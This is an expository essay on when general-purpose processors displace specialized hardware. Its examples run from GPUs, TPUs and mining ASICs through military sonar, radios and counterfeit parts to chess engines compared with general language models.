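Thompson and Spanuth classify the GPU as a specialized processor, and most software still cannot run on one. But scientists, AI developers and film studios now program the same GPUs for different work. A GPU is more specialized than a CPU but more general than a chip that runs only neural networks. The shift from CPUs to GPUs therefore counts as a return to specialization, but GPUs were also the most general of the alternatives, and they won with the help of high sales volume, which had also helped microprocessors beat Cray.

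### Google's TPU

In 2013, Google had to choose between GPUs and a more specialized chip. It calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its neural networks would need twice as much data-center capacity. Its engineers took 15 months to develop the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an ASIC that runs only neural networks. Outside experts estimated the fixed cost at tens of millions of dollars. Google reported a gain equal to seven years of ordinary progress in chips, or about elevenfold if performance doubles every two years.

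The first TPU could only run networks that Google had already trained on other chips. The second, released in 2017, could also train them, and Google said that it trained a large translation model eight times as fast as the best GPUs. Nvidia disputed many of Google's comparisons because they used an older GPU. This objection matters for the break-even calculation because TPUs compete with GPUs, which improved much faster than CPUs. Nvidia also added circuits for matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, to its more general chips, which gave them part of the TPU's advantage. Intel had done the same with vector processing.

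### Mining chips and Anton

Bitcoin mining moved to specialized chips faster than AI did. Miners compete to find a number that gives a suitable result when run through a fixed formula with other data. The work consists of independent guesses, needs almost no memory and never changes. People mined on ordinary processors in 2009 and on GPUs from 2010. The first machines with purpose-built chips (ASICs) arrived in 2013 and were roughly 100 times as fast as a good GPU.

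Competition pushed almost all Bitcoin miners to switch to ASICs. The Bitcoin network adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle about every two weeks to keep the number of new coins steady, so miners with faster machines get a larger share of the same reward. Once enough miners had ASICs, a miner with GPUs spent more on electricity than the coins were worth. Thompson and Spanuth expect that miners would have specialized even if general chips had kept improving rapidly.

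D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, built its Anton supercomputers for a much smaller market. The machines simulate how proteins and other molecules move by calculating the forces on every atom, moving the atoms slightly and repeating. Each step covers a few millionths of a billionth of a second and cannot start until the previous one is finished. The first Anton began work in 2008. In 2014 the laboratory reported that the second version could simulate 85 microseconds a day for a standard test system of 23,558 atoms, 180 times as fast as any general-purpose machine. At that speed, simulating one millisecond takes 12 days, while the fastest general-purpose machine would have needed almost six years.

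The break-even formula implies that Anton was not worth building. If the laboratory made 5,000 chips at the paper's costs, T would be 242 years, and the break-even lead would be more than six million even with general chips improving 8 percent a year. The formula fails here because it counts only the total amount of computing. The laboratory wanted one long simulation soon, and buying more general chips does little to speed up steps that must happen in order. However, Anton did not take over its field. Most researchers run shorter simulations on GPUs, which made three common molecular simulation programs between 6 and 34 times faster in Nvidia's tests.

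### Supercomputers since 2018

Supercomputers provide the best public record of the shift because the TOP500 list shows which machines use accelerators, extra chips such as GPUs that handle the heaviest calculations. Before 2010, only a handful of the 500 machines used them. According to TOP500, 255 did in November 2025 and 276 did in June 2026. In November 2026 the number was 291, or 58 percent, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

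The change went faster than Thompson and Spanuth had projected. Their trend line for new machines on the list, extended to 2025, implies that 43 percent would have accelerators. The Next Platform (2025) counted about 76 percent that November. Accelerated machines also had 86 percent of the whole list's combined performance. But almost all of their accelerators were GPUs from Nvidia, AMD or Intel. Other kinds supplied less than 1 percent of accelerated performance, so public supercomputing had moved from CPUs to GPUs but had barely adopted other accelerators.

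The fastest machine on the list, China's LineShine, is an exception because it has no accelerators. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, reports that US export controls kept its builders from getting American GPUs. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, writes that an all-CPU machine is relatively simple, limited mainly by space and power, and that China has the money for both. But LineShine's custom processor, with 304 cores and built-in vector units, is not a mass-market chip.

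LineShine's results also show where GPUs keep their advantage. On Linpack, which uses 64-bit numbers, LineShine is 21.5 percent faster than the American machine El Capitan, which uses AMD accelerators. On a related benchmark that allows less precise numbers for most of the work, El Capitan is more than twice as fast, at 16.7 billion billion calculations per second compared with LineShine's 7.9, according to TOP500's June figures. Neural networks work well with low-precision numbers, so GPU makers have devoted much of their recent effort to low-precision calculation.

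The list now leaves out most of the growth in specialized computing. Only 27 new systems joined it in November 2026, the fewest ever, which Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributes to AI data centers taking the new hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimates, in figures quoted by 翁, that the world's installed AI chips have the combined computing capacity of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 GPUs. Five American cloud companies controlled about 71 percent of that capacity at the end of 2025.

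### The market for custom AI chips

This concentration favors custom chips, because one company can order enough of them to cover the fixed cost. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design their own. Google also rents out its TPUs, and in October 2025 Anthropic said it planned to use up to a million of them. That same month, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced that they would deploy chips designed by OpenAI, starting in the second half of 2026 and eventually using 10 gigawatts of power.

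With the paper's cost figures, a run of a million chips needs a lead of only 2, even against general chips that improve 48 percent a year. Today's AI chips cost far more than $30 million to develop, but each one also costs thousands of dollars to make, and the formula depends on the ratio of development cost to cost per chip. With $500 million of fixed cost and $5,000 per chip, the break-even lead would be about 1.6.

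The assumption of equal markups fits this market badly. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75 percent for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so it charged about four times what its products cost to produce. A company that designs its own chip avoids much of that markup, although it usually pays a smaller one to a partner such as Broadcom. The formula misses this benefit because it assumes the buyer uses chips one after another, so its break-even lead is never below 1. A data center runs thousands of chips in parallel, where a chip with half the speed of a GPU at a quarter of the price does twice as much work per dollar, not counting electricity and programming costs.

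GPUs keep their advantage where the work may change. Google took 15 months to develop its first TPU, and a company that orders a custom chip today has to guess which calculations its AI models will need when the chip arrives. A company that buys GPUs can change its software if those calculations change.

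## Commercial parts in military electronics

Google and Amazon can order enough chips to cover the cost of designing their own. Armed forces also want custom parts, but they buy far fewer. Their smaller orders mattered little in the early 1960s, when US military and space programs bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms produced. By the 1990s the military share of the chip market had fallen to a percent or two, because sales of computers and consumer electronics had grown much faster.

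The military had good reasons to want its own parts. A missile has to work the first time, even after years in storage, and a radio in a tank has to survive heat, dust and constant shaking. Chipmakers typically rate commercial chips for temperatures from 0 to 70 °C and military ones from −55 to 125 °C. The Pentagon therefore wrote detailed military specifications, or *milspecs*, for how suppliers had to make and test an item. It also set its own processor standards. In 1980, for example, the US Air Force published MIL-STD-1750A, a standard instruction set for aircraft computers, and several firms built chips to it.

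Developers could spread the cost of a custom military chip over only a few thousand aircraft or missiles, the same disadvantage that custom supercomputer processors faced. Chipmakers also had less and less reason to run separate production lines for a customer as small as the military.

### The Perry memorandum

The Defense Department had been trying for more than 20 years to rely less on milspecs, with only modest success, according to *Acquisition Reform* (1994) by the GAO, Congress's audit office. On June 29, 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry reversed the order of preference in a memorandum, *Specifications & Standards* (1994). Program managers now had to describe the performance they needed and leave the design to the supplier. If that was impracticable, they had to use a civilian standard. They could use a milspec only as a last resort and with a waiver.

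Perry argued that the department could not afford a separate defense industry and could not do without the technical advances that commercial firms were making every week. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) put the expected savings from a review of more than 30,000 specifications at close to $1 billion a year. The memorandum also cut direct government oversight by replacing some testing and inspection with controls on the supplier's own processes. A later Department of Defense memorandum extended the change to existing contracts because factories were running several management systems for the same purpose.

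The policy allowed some exceptions. The Navy's nuclear propulsion office could still set its own specifications, and buyers reordering items already in the inventory needed no waiver. Perry also thought that the standards weren't the root cause of unique military systems. His memorandum traced these systems to the earlier stage when officials decide what a weapon has to do. If they ask for something that no commercial product can do, a supplier has to develop it, however the specification is written.

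### Submarine sonar

In the mid-1990s the US Navy realized that foreign submarines had become so quiet that its own could no longer count on hearing them first. The usual development program would have cost billions of dollars and taken 12 years or more, according to William Johnson, a manager of the program the Navy chose instead. Johnson's *The A-RCI Process* (2004) describes that program, Acoustic Rapid COTS (commercial off-the-shelf) Insertion, or A-RCI. Slides in Johnson's *Changes in Submarine Sonar* show that an expert panel had advised the Navy to put commercial hardware into an open design and to use recordings of real encounters at sea.

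The Navy kept the existing sensors, such as the towed array, a long line of underwater microphones that trails behind the submarine. It replaced the custom central processors with commercial computers. This was harder than a simple hardware swap because the old sonar was a single integrated system, in which a small software change could disrupt seemingly unrelated functions.

Engineers first split the software into modules with fixed interfaces. They then added a layer called *transportable middleware*, which passes requests from the sonar programs to whatever processor and operating system the computer uses. When a new processor arrives, engineers can adapt the middleware and leave the sonar programs mostly unchanged. They could also reuse a module written for one sonar in another, or on a surface ship.

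Hardware and software could then change on separate schedules. The Navy produced a new software build every year and chose new processors every two years. A given submarine received new software about every two years and new processors about every four (Boudreau, *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion*, Naval Postgraduate School case study, 2006). Work on an early build with more than a million lines of code began in January 1999, and the build was delivered aboard the submarine USS Memphis in March 2000.

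Small firms, universities, government laboratories and large contractors competed to supply the algorithms for each build. They went through four steps:

1. Reviewers surveyed new algorithms and estimated how useful, mature and demanding of computing power each one was.
2. They ran the most promising on recordings from US submarine exercises and from naval intelligence, scoring all of them on the same data with the same measures. Artificial data had proved poor at uncovering problems.
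3. An integrator combined the winners into a complete processing chain, and an independent group tested the chain on recorded data with sailors present.
4. The same group tested the build on a submarine at sea.

Boudreau gives these results for sonar operators using the old system and two of the new builds:

| | Old sonar | 1998 build | 2000 build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' success rate in detecting targets | 23% | 49% | 87% |
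| False alarms per run | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Time of first detection | Baseline | 9 minutes earlier | 27 minutes earlier |
| Time operators held contact | Baseline | 10 minutes longer | 25 minutes longer |

The last row may understate the gain, because the recordings sometimes ended before the operator lost the target. Sources differ on what the more famous claim of a sevenfold improvement refers to. Johnson applies it to towed-array performance and Boudreau to processing capability, while a Navy official whom Johnson quotes gave it as the upper end of early results for tracking range.

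By Johnson's figures, processing cost fell to a sixtieth of its former level. In preliminary Navy data covering ten years, development, production and maintenance together cost about a fifth as much as for the old system. Commercial processors were also small enough for the Navy to install powered spares in the same cabinets, so a crew could switch to a spare without opening a cabinet at sea. Sailors, however, had to learn new versions frequently, and at first they could use only one display for the towed array. The program also needed development money every year, whereas the Pentagon normally budgets for development first and production afterwards.

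Most of these figures come from people who ran the program. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of weapons, agreed in its 2006 report on the sonar that the system was better than its predecessors and that the hardware upgrades had avoided obsolescence. But it found the 2003 build ineffective against diesel submarines and at detecting and avoiding mines. Analysis after the trials showed that the targets' signals had been present in the data, and DOT&E concluded that operators had lacked the tools or training to notice them. The result does not contradict the tests on recordings, because diesel submarines are very quiet on battery power and these trials used later software. It does show that good scores on recordings did not guarantee detection at sea.

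DOT&E also lacked the data to show that one build was better than the last, and it repeated this finding in its 2008 report. The Navy kept sending new builds to sea before operational testing was complete, because end-to-end tests are slow and use submarines needed for other work. By 2022 the sonar was on every Navy submarine, and testing still lagged. The Navy had begun installing one build in August 2019 and another in November 2020, but there was still not enough data to assess either, according to DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)* (2022). The Navy had cancelled one test when the submarine got a more urgent assignment.

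General processors replaced specialized ones in the sonar, but the product remained specialized, with its own sensors and signal-processing programs. The general chips made frequent improvement affordable, though much of the improvement came from algorithms that had no use outside sonar.

### The Joint Tactical Radio System

In 1997 the Pentagon began a program to develop general-purpose military radios. Army vehicles carried several radios because each type used its own *waveform*, the signal format and rules that two radios must share to communicate. The Joint Tactical Radio System, or JTRS, was meant to replace them with a family of software-defined radios, which load waveforms as programs. One radio in a vehicle could then communicate with several kinds of older radio, and a new Wideband Networking Waveform would link moving vehicles into a data network.

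In 2002 the Department of Defense planned to build 108,388 of the vehicle radios, later named Ground Mobile Radios, for $14.4 billion in 2002 dollars. It cancelled them in October 2011 after spending $1.65 billion on development and receiving 91 development sets, according to the program's final *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* to Congress (2011). The report lists demonstrated performance as "TBD" (to be determined) for every key requirement.

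The immediate trigger was a cut in the planned order from 86,209 radios to 10,293, after the Army redesigned its network and the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems, a set of vehicles that would have carried the radio. The final development bill of $1.45 billion in 2002 dollars came to about $141,000 per radio, more than the $133,000 originally planned for each finished radio, including its share of development. The increase in unit cost passed the limit in the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires the Pentagon to justify such a program to Congress or end it.

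The radio also had technical problems. GAO warned in *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) that the program had entered development without the knowledge it needed, and that this had already caused cost and schedule problems. The requirements shrank over time. For example, the 2002 plan called for a vehicle set that could use eight channels at once as well as GPS, but by the end the estimate was four channels.

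DOT&E's *Joint Tactical Radio System (JTRS) Ground Mobile Radio (GMR)* describes the Army's test of the radio with soldiers in the summer of 2011. The radio averaged 125 hours between serious failures, against a requirement of 466. Its new network was supposed to work between moving vehicles, but it fell short of what the unit expected even after contractors put up 100-foot towers to extend its range. The Army's evaluators objected to the radio's size, weight, heat, power use and complexity, and recommended that the Army stop developing it. Soldiers preferred a commercial network-management program to the one made for JTRS.

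The Pentagon then decided to test and buy existing radios, according to Defense One's *DOD axes ground mobile radio portion of JTRS program* (2011). The general design's waveform software, including the Wideband Networking Waveform, survived and moved to a new office in October 2012, according to the Department of Defense's *JTN December 31, 2012 SAR* (2013).

JTRS and the sonar program both separated software from hardware, so that separation cannot explain why only the sonar program worked. The sonar program bought general computers that millions of other customers had already paid to develop, and it replaced the old system in pieces, starting with the towed array. JTRS had to develop general hardware for a single customer. Its vehicle set also had to do the work of several mature radios, each designed for one job, in a confined space before it was worth installing.

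### Obsolete and counterfeit parts

Commercial chips created a new problem because manufacturers stop making them when the main market moves to newer ones, often within a few years, while a fighter aircraft may fly for decades.

Designers of the F-22 fighter chose Intel's i960 processor for its main computers and fixed the baseline in 1991. Each i960 ran about 30 million operations a second, and engineers could add modules if they needed more speed, according to *F-22 avionics designers rely on obsolescent electronics, but plan for future upgrades* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. The aircraft entered service in December 2005. Ordinary processors had been improving by about 52 percent a year, and at that rate the newest would have been about 350 times as fast as the i960. Designers had not found a function that the F-22's computers could not handle, but the parts were obsolescent, and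 the designers already expected to replace the signal processors with a newer commercial type.

Hundreds of the aircraft's parts went out of production every year. When that happens, a program manager can buy a lifetime supply, find another source, or redesign the equipment and test it again. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Problem of Outdated Avionics*, Air Force officials complained that contractors willing to make an old part could charge a very high price. The sonar program had avoided this by planning to replace its processors before they became scarce. Replacing processors is easier in a submarine that returns to port between deployments than in a fighter whose flight software needs new safety tests after the change.

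Buyers who could not get an old part from its maker often went to independent distributors, some of which sold fakes. At a November 2011 hearing, published as *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), the Senate Armed Services Committee heard that defense contractors and their test companies had reported 1,800 suspected cases over two years, involving about a million parts. Investigators traced about 100 of the cases, and more than 70 percent of those led to China.

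Many counterfeits were genuine chips from scrapped electronics. Workers removed them from old circuit boards, sanded off the markings and printed new ones, sometimes for a higher speed or a wider temperature range than the chip could handle. Such a chip may pass its first tests and fail later. One supplier of cockpit displays noticed a problem only when the failure rate of a memory chip rose from 8.5 to 27 percent. By then it had installed chips from the suspect batch in more than 500 units. The Missile Defense Agency found suspect memory chips in the computers of its THAAD interceptors, and replacing them cost nearly $2.7 million.

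GAO investigators bought 13 parts online while undercover (GAO, 2011). Laboratory results were complete for seven, and none of those was authentic. The sample was small, and GAO deliberately requested rare or obsolete parts, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary purchases.

In its May 2012 report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain*, the committee blamed weak testing, the defense industry's reliance on unvetted distributors, and contracts that let companies charge the government for replacing fakes. Most of the 1,800 cases had apparently gone unreported. A law passed in December 2011 already required contractors to report suspect parts within 60 days and to buy from original makers, their authorized dealers or trusted suppliers.

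In IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry* (2012), Michele Nash-Hoff, the owner of an electronics sales company, partly blamed the counterfeits on the policy of replacing milspec components with off-the-shelf ones. The Senate's cases support this only in part. The chairman, Carl Levin, pointed to systems 10 or 20 years old whose parts were no longer in production, but military chips can go out of production too. Fakes also turned up in new aircraft, including the Navy's P-8A, where a used chip sold as new fell out of its socket. In those cases the problem lay in the chain of resellers, whatever standard the original chip had met.

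### What kept bespoke parts in use

Some military and space equipment kept its specialized parts throughout. Reordering an old part is often easier than redesigning the equipment around a new one, and Perry's memorandum required no waiver for reorders. Secrecy is another reason, since the National Security Agency has to certify the encryption in military radios. The Pentagon ordered this work completed for the cancelled JTRS radio so that later radios could use it.

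Timing requirements can rule out a flexible design. A computer that guides an interceptor must finish each calculation by a fixed deadline, and a processor that is fast on average can still miss a deadline. Each layer of software between the program and the processor can add delay. Boudreau thought that the sonar program's modular approach suited missile defense in general, but that real-time intercept calculations might limit how fully engineers could adopt it.

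Radiation is the best-known reason to use specialized processors. A fast particle from the sun or deep space can flip a stored bit or cause a short circuit, and damage also builds up over the years. Makers of *radiation-hardened* chips guard against both with different transistor designs and duplicate circuits. Few customers need such chips, and qualifying them takes years, so they trail commercial processors by a decade or more.

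NASA sent both radiation-hardened and commercial processors to Mars on the same mission. The Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021, uses the RAD750, a hardened version of a processor found in Apple computers in the late 1990s. It runs at no more than 200 megahertz. Ingenuity, the small helicopter the rover carried, used a Snapdragon 801, a 2014 phone processor with four cores and a clock more than ten times as fast. The helicopter needed that speed to navigate itself by camera in flight, because radio signals take minutes to reach Earth. Two microcontrollers made for cars kept the aircraft stable, and a more radiation-tolerant chip monitored them and could switch from one to the other.

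The difference in cost explains much of the choice. Perseverance cost about $2.7 billion and Ingenuity about $85 million. If an unhardened main processor raised the chance of losing the vehicle by five percentage points, it would add about $135 million to the expected loss for the rover but only about $4 million for the helicopter, which NASA had sent as a demonstration of up to five flights. Ingenuity flew 72 times before a damaged rotor grounded it in January 2024, but one success does not establish how often a phone chip would survive on Mars.

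### General AI models in defense

Frontier general-purpose AI models have entered the US military mainly as software for analysis and office work. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website where the department's roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors could use Google's Gemini to do research, draft documents and analyze images and video. Some uses are closer to combat. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the military used its Claude models for work that included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

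AI suppliers also have more influence over their customers than chip suppliers do. A chipmaker usually has no say over what a customer computes, but an AI company sets terms of use. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

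Militaries still use dedicated systems to detect, jam and hit targets. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers several still in development, including a new jamming pod and a missile that homes in on air-defense radars. FlightGlobal reported that the pod did as well as its predecessor against the threats in open-air tests, and sometimes better, but was not yet reliable enough for missions. The missile succeeded in only one of three tests that year. Submarine crews search for other submarines and for mines with the A-RCI sonar, whose commercial processors run programs written for that purpose.

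Moving general models into these functions would add to the work of a much smaller testing office. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, projecting savings of $300 million a year. By February 2026, the office's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 active programs on one of the Pentagon's fast acquisition routes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The Navy's testers had already fallen two to three years behind on sonar software that changed every two years. A general model could be several versions out of date before they finished testing it.

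## General learning methods and specialized players in games

Chess programmers can compare two versions of a program by having them play thousands of games overnight, whereas the Navy's testers often could not show that one sonar build was better than the last. Little is at stake in a game, but no other field measures strength so precisely, so we can date each time one kind of player overtook another.

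Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player with d more points than an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game on average, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 means 91 percent. Only differences in rating matter, and only among players with common opponents, so a rating of 2200 on a chess website and the same rating on a list of chess programs can mean quite different strengths.

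### From chess chips to personal computers

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Deep Blue was a parallel computer with 480 chips that IBM had designed solely to analyze chess positions. General processors searched the first few moves, and the chess chips searched the moves after those. Together they examined up to 200 million positions a second. The chips scored each position on about 8,000 features, such as king safety, and the designers set most of the weights by hand with advice from grandmasters.

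Custom hardware stayed competitive for several years. In 2005 Hydra, a cluster of computers with reprogrammable chips set up for chess, beat the British grandmaster Michael Adams by 5.5 to 0.5. Late in 2006 the commercial program Deep Fritz, running on a PC with two Intel processors, beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2. Kramnik had drawn a match with an older version four years earlier. Deep Fritz examined about 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's peak. But programmers had found better ways to abandon unpromising lines early, so it typically looked 17 or 18 half-moves ahead, compared with about 12 for Deep Blue, although Deep Blue followed forcing lines much further. The score slightly overstates the program's advantage, because Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move in the second game.

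General processors displaced chess chips for much the same reason they displaced Cray's processors. IBM designed its chips for a single machine, while millions of PC buyers funded the development of Intel's. The chess programs that ran on PCs remained specialized.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

For the next decade, the best chess programs, or *engines*, combined a fast search with an evaluation formula that people had written and tuned. By 2017 the strongest was Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop. That December, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess, had beaten Stockfish.

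AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes in a position and gives two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move. The other is a value, v, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The network starts with random settings and improves by playing against itself:

1. **Search.** Before each move the program runs 800 simulations. Each one starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + cP√N/(1 + n). Q is the average value found after that move so far, P is the network's probability for it, N counts visits to the position, n counts how often the search has tried the move, and c is a weighting factor. The second term steers the search toward moves that the network favors but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path.
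2. **Play.** The program chooses among the moves in proportion to how often the search tried each one, and continues until the game ends.
3. **Learning.** Training adjusts the network so that v moves closer to the game's actual result, z, and the move probabilities, p, move closer to π, the share of simulations that went to each move. The quantity to minimize is (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights.

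Search plays better than the network alone, so training the network to copy the search improves it, which makes the next search stronger. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs. A single one of these chips would have needed about five years.

In the match that DeepMind reported in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64 percent or a lead of about 100 Elo points. Chess programmers objected to the conditions. Both sides had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use the methods its developers had worked hard on for deciding when to spend extra time. Stockfish also had no library of opening moves and only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, too little for its 64 parallel threads. Tord Romstad, one of its original developers, thought the result meant little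 with these settings.

DeepMind answered in *Science* in December 2018 with the results of a 1,000-game match. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839. That is a lead of about 52 Elo points, roughly half the earlier figure. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with an opening library. The hardware remained hard to compare, because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and examined 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish. DeepMind never released the program, so outsiders could not repeat the match.

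The same method beat the best available programs in shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Each game had its own network, with inputs and outputs that fit only that game's board, so the general learning method produced three specialized players.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, extended the method to games whose rules the program does not know. It learns three functions. The first turns an observation, such as a board or a video game screen, into an internal list of numbers. The second takes that list and a possible move and predicts the next list and any reward. The third predicts good moves and the likely outcome from a list. MuZero searches ahead with this learned model, whereas AlphaZero uses the game's actual rules. MuZero still received the legal moves for the actual position from the game. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record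 for average performance on 57 Atari video games. DeepMind again trained a separate network for every game.

### Stockfish's recovery

Volunteers soon built an open version of AlphaZero, called Leela Chess Zero, which made fairer tests possible. Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main tournament for engines, in 2019 and again in early 2020. Stockfish won the title back that summer.

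In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network of a type Yu Nasu had invented for shogi programs. The network's inputs record where each piece stands relative to the king. A move changes only a few of the roughly 41,000 possible inputs, so the program can adjust its earlier sums instead of recalculating them. The network runs on the vector units in ordinary processors and needs no graphics card. With the network, Stockfish examined fewer positions per second but gained about 90 Elo points in its developers' tests.

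The first network learned from Stockfish's own evaluations, and later ones also learned from games that Leela had played. In July 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation formula. Stockfish won every TCEC season from 18 (2020) to 27 (2025). By August 2025 it had passed 3,700 Elo, according to a headline on the news site Chessdom (*Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*). *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026) gives its March 2026 rating on another list, CCRL, as 3,653. In October 2026 the programmer Marcus still used the latest version, Stockfish 18, to score every legal move in the test positions for *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (2026).

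AlphaZero's approach thus changed how the leading engine evaluates positions, but Stockfish absorbed the idea and kept its users.

### How frontier general models play

Frontier general models learn chess mostly as a by-product of predicting text. In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, launched Game Arena, where these models play each other. OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition. According to Chessdom, the models played from text alone, with no tools or move validation.

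*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the current rules. A model receives the chess position and the list of earlier moves. It must work out for itself which moves are legal, and it loses the game after four failed attempts at a move. In 40 games per pairing among models available in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash finished well ahead of o3 and GPT-5.2. The models played about equally well in the opening, where they could rely on memorized moves, but diverged in the middlegame. The weaker models also tried more illegal moves as games went on, often leaving their own king in check.

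Game Arena's ratings cannot show the gap between models and engines, because its scale sets the weakest model at zero. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, measured this gap directly by playing each model against eight engines of known strength, for 32 games in all. They limited Stockfish to a fixed number of positions per move and placed the results on the rating scale for fast games on the chess website Lichess. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives the paper's rating for Leela's network.

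| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network, playing without search | 2987 |
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions per move | 2838 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions per move | 2597 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions per move | 2085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

By the Elo formula, Gemini would score about 2.5 points in 100 games against Stockfish limited to 3,000 positions, which a laptop can examine in a few thousandths of a second. GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15 a game.

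Newer models have not closed the gap. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a running leaderboard, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first among general models at 2243, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. Most models on the list have played few games. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating is based on 13 games, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2038 to 2449. The leaderboard rates GPT-5.6 Sol almost 500 points lower than Bhaskar and colleagues do, possibly because it uses different prompts and the scale for slower Lichess games.

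Progress has been fast but uneven. Of the models that *LLM CHESS* (2025) placed on chess.com's rating scale, only o3 was stronger than the site's average player. In Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), no frontier model solved 40 percent of the 100 new puzzles in December 2025, while the two best human players each solved 75 percent of a sample of 20. Eleven months later the leading general model was a strong club player. But on chessbenchllm's list, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, plays about as well as a program that picks legal moves at random, and a GPT-3.5 model from 2023 is more than 1,200 points ahead of it. A buyer who relied on a general model for one narrow skill could lose that skill with the next release.

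For language models, training on chess matters more than size. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) estimated a rating of 2630 for one language model trained on chess, compared with about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) summarizes work in which Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined a language model with search. The system reached grandmaster strength while examining about as many positions as a human player. The model also played Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant, so it was more general than AlphaZero's networks, but its training data consisted of board games.

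The tests above gave the models no chess engine or other playing aid. A general model that is allowed to call Stockfish can play Stockfish's moves. Coding agents can also write their own engines. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) tested engines that such agents had written in many languages, and the strongest reached a rating of about 2096 against calibrated opponents.

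Queen, the strongest player that explains its moves in words, contains the network of the chess engine Leela. Bhaskar and colleagues connected that network to a small language model and trained the combination, which reached a rating of 2697. Removing Leela's network at an early stage of training cut the rating from 1782 to 514, and that version lost every game. GPT-5.6 Sol, used as the judge, still rated general models' explanations of chess concepts higher than Queen's. It gave itself 3.61 out of 5 and Queen 2.76, though it may have favored its own style.

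### Other games

Skill in one game did not predict skill in another. Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Game Arena was adding poker and Werewolf, a game in which players argue over who is secretly a werewolf. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of models play 20,000 hands of two-player poker, dealing every hand twice with the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-5.2 won the most, at 46.6 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands. Gemini 3 Pro, the best at chess, lost 15.2 per 100 hands, while Claude Opus 4.5, one of the weakest at chess, made a profit.

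These results compare general models only with each other. A dedicated program, Libratus, had already beaten four leading professionals at the same kind of poker in 2017. Gemini 3 Pro finished first in Werewolf, which has no equivalent of Stockfish. General models are the natural choice in games that depend on conversation or that too few people play to justify a dedicated engine.

They can also start a new game from its rulebook, while AlphaZero needed millions of practice games. But they do not yet improve much from practice. Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times in a row and encouraged them to take notes. All three stayed far below the expert's score of 20 out of 21 and showed almost no sign of learning. Improving through practice is the main advantage of AlphaZero's method over a general model when the goal is to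 excel at one game.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

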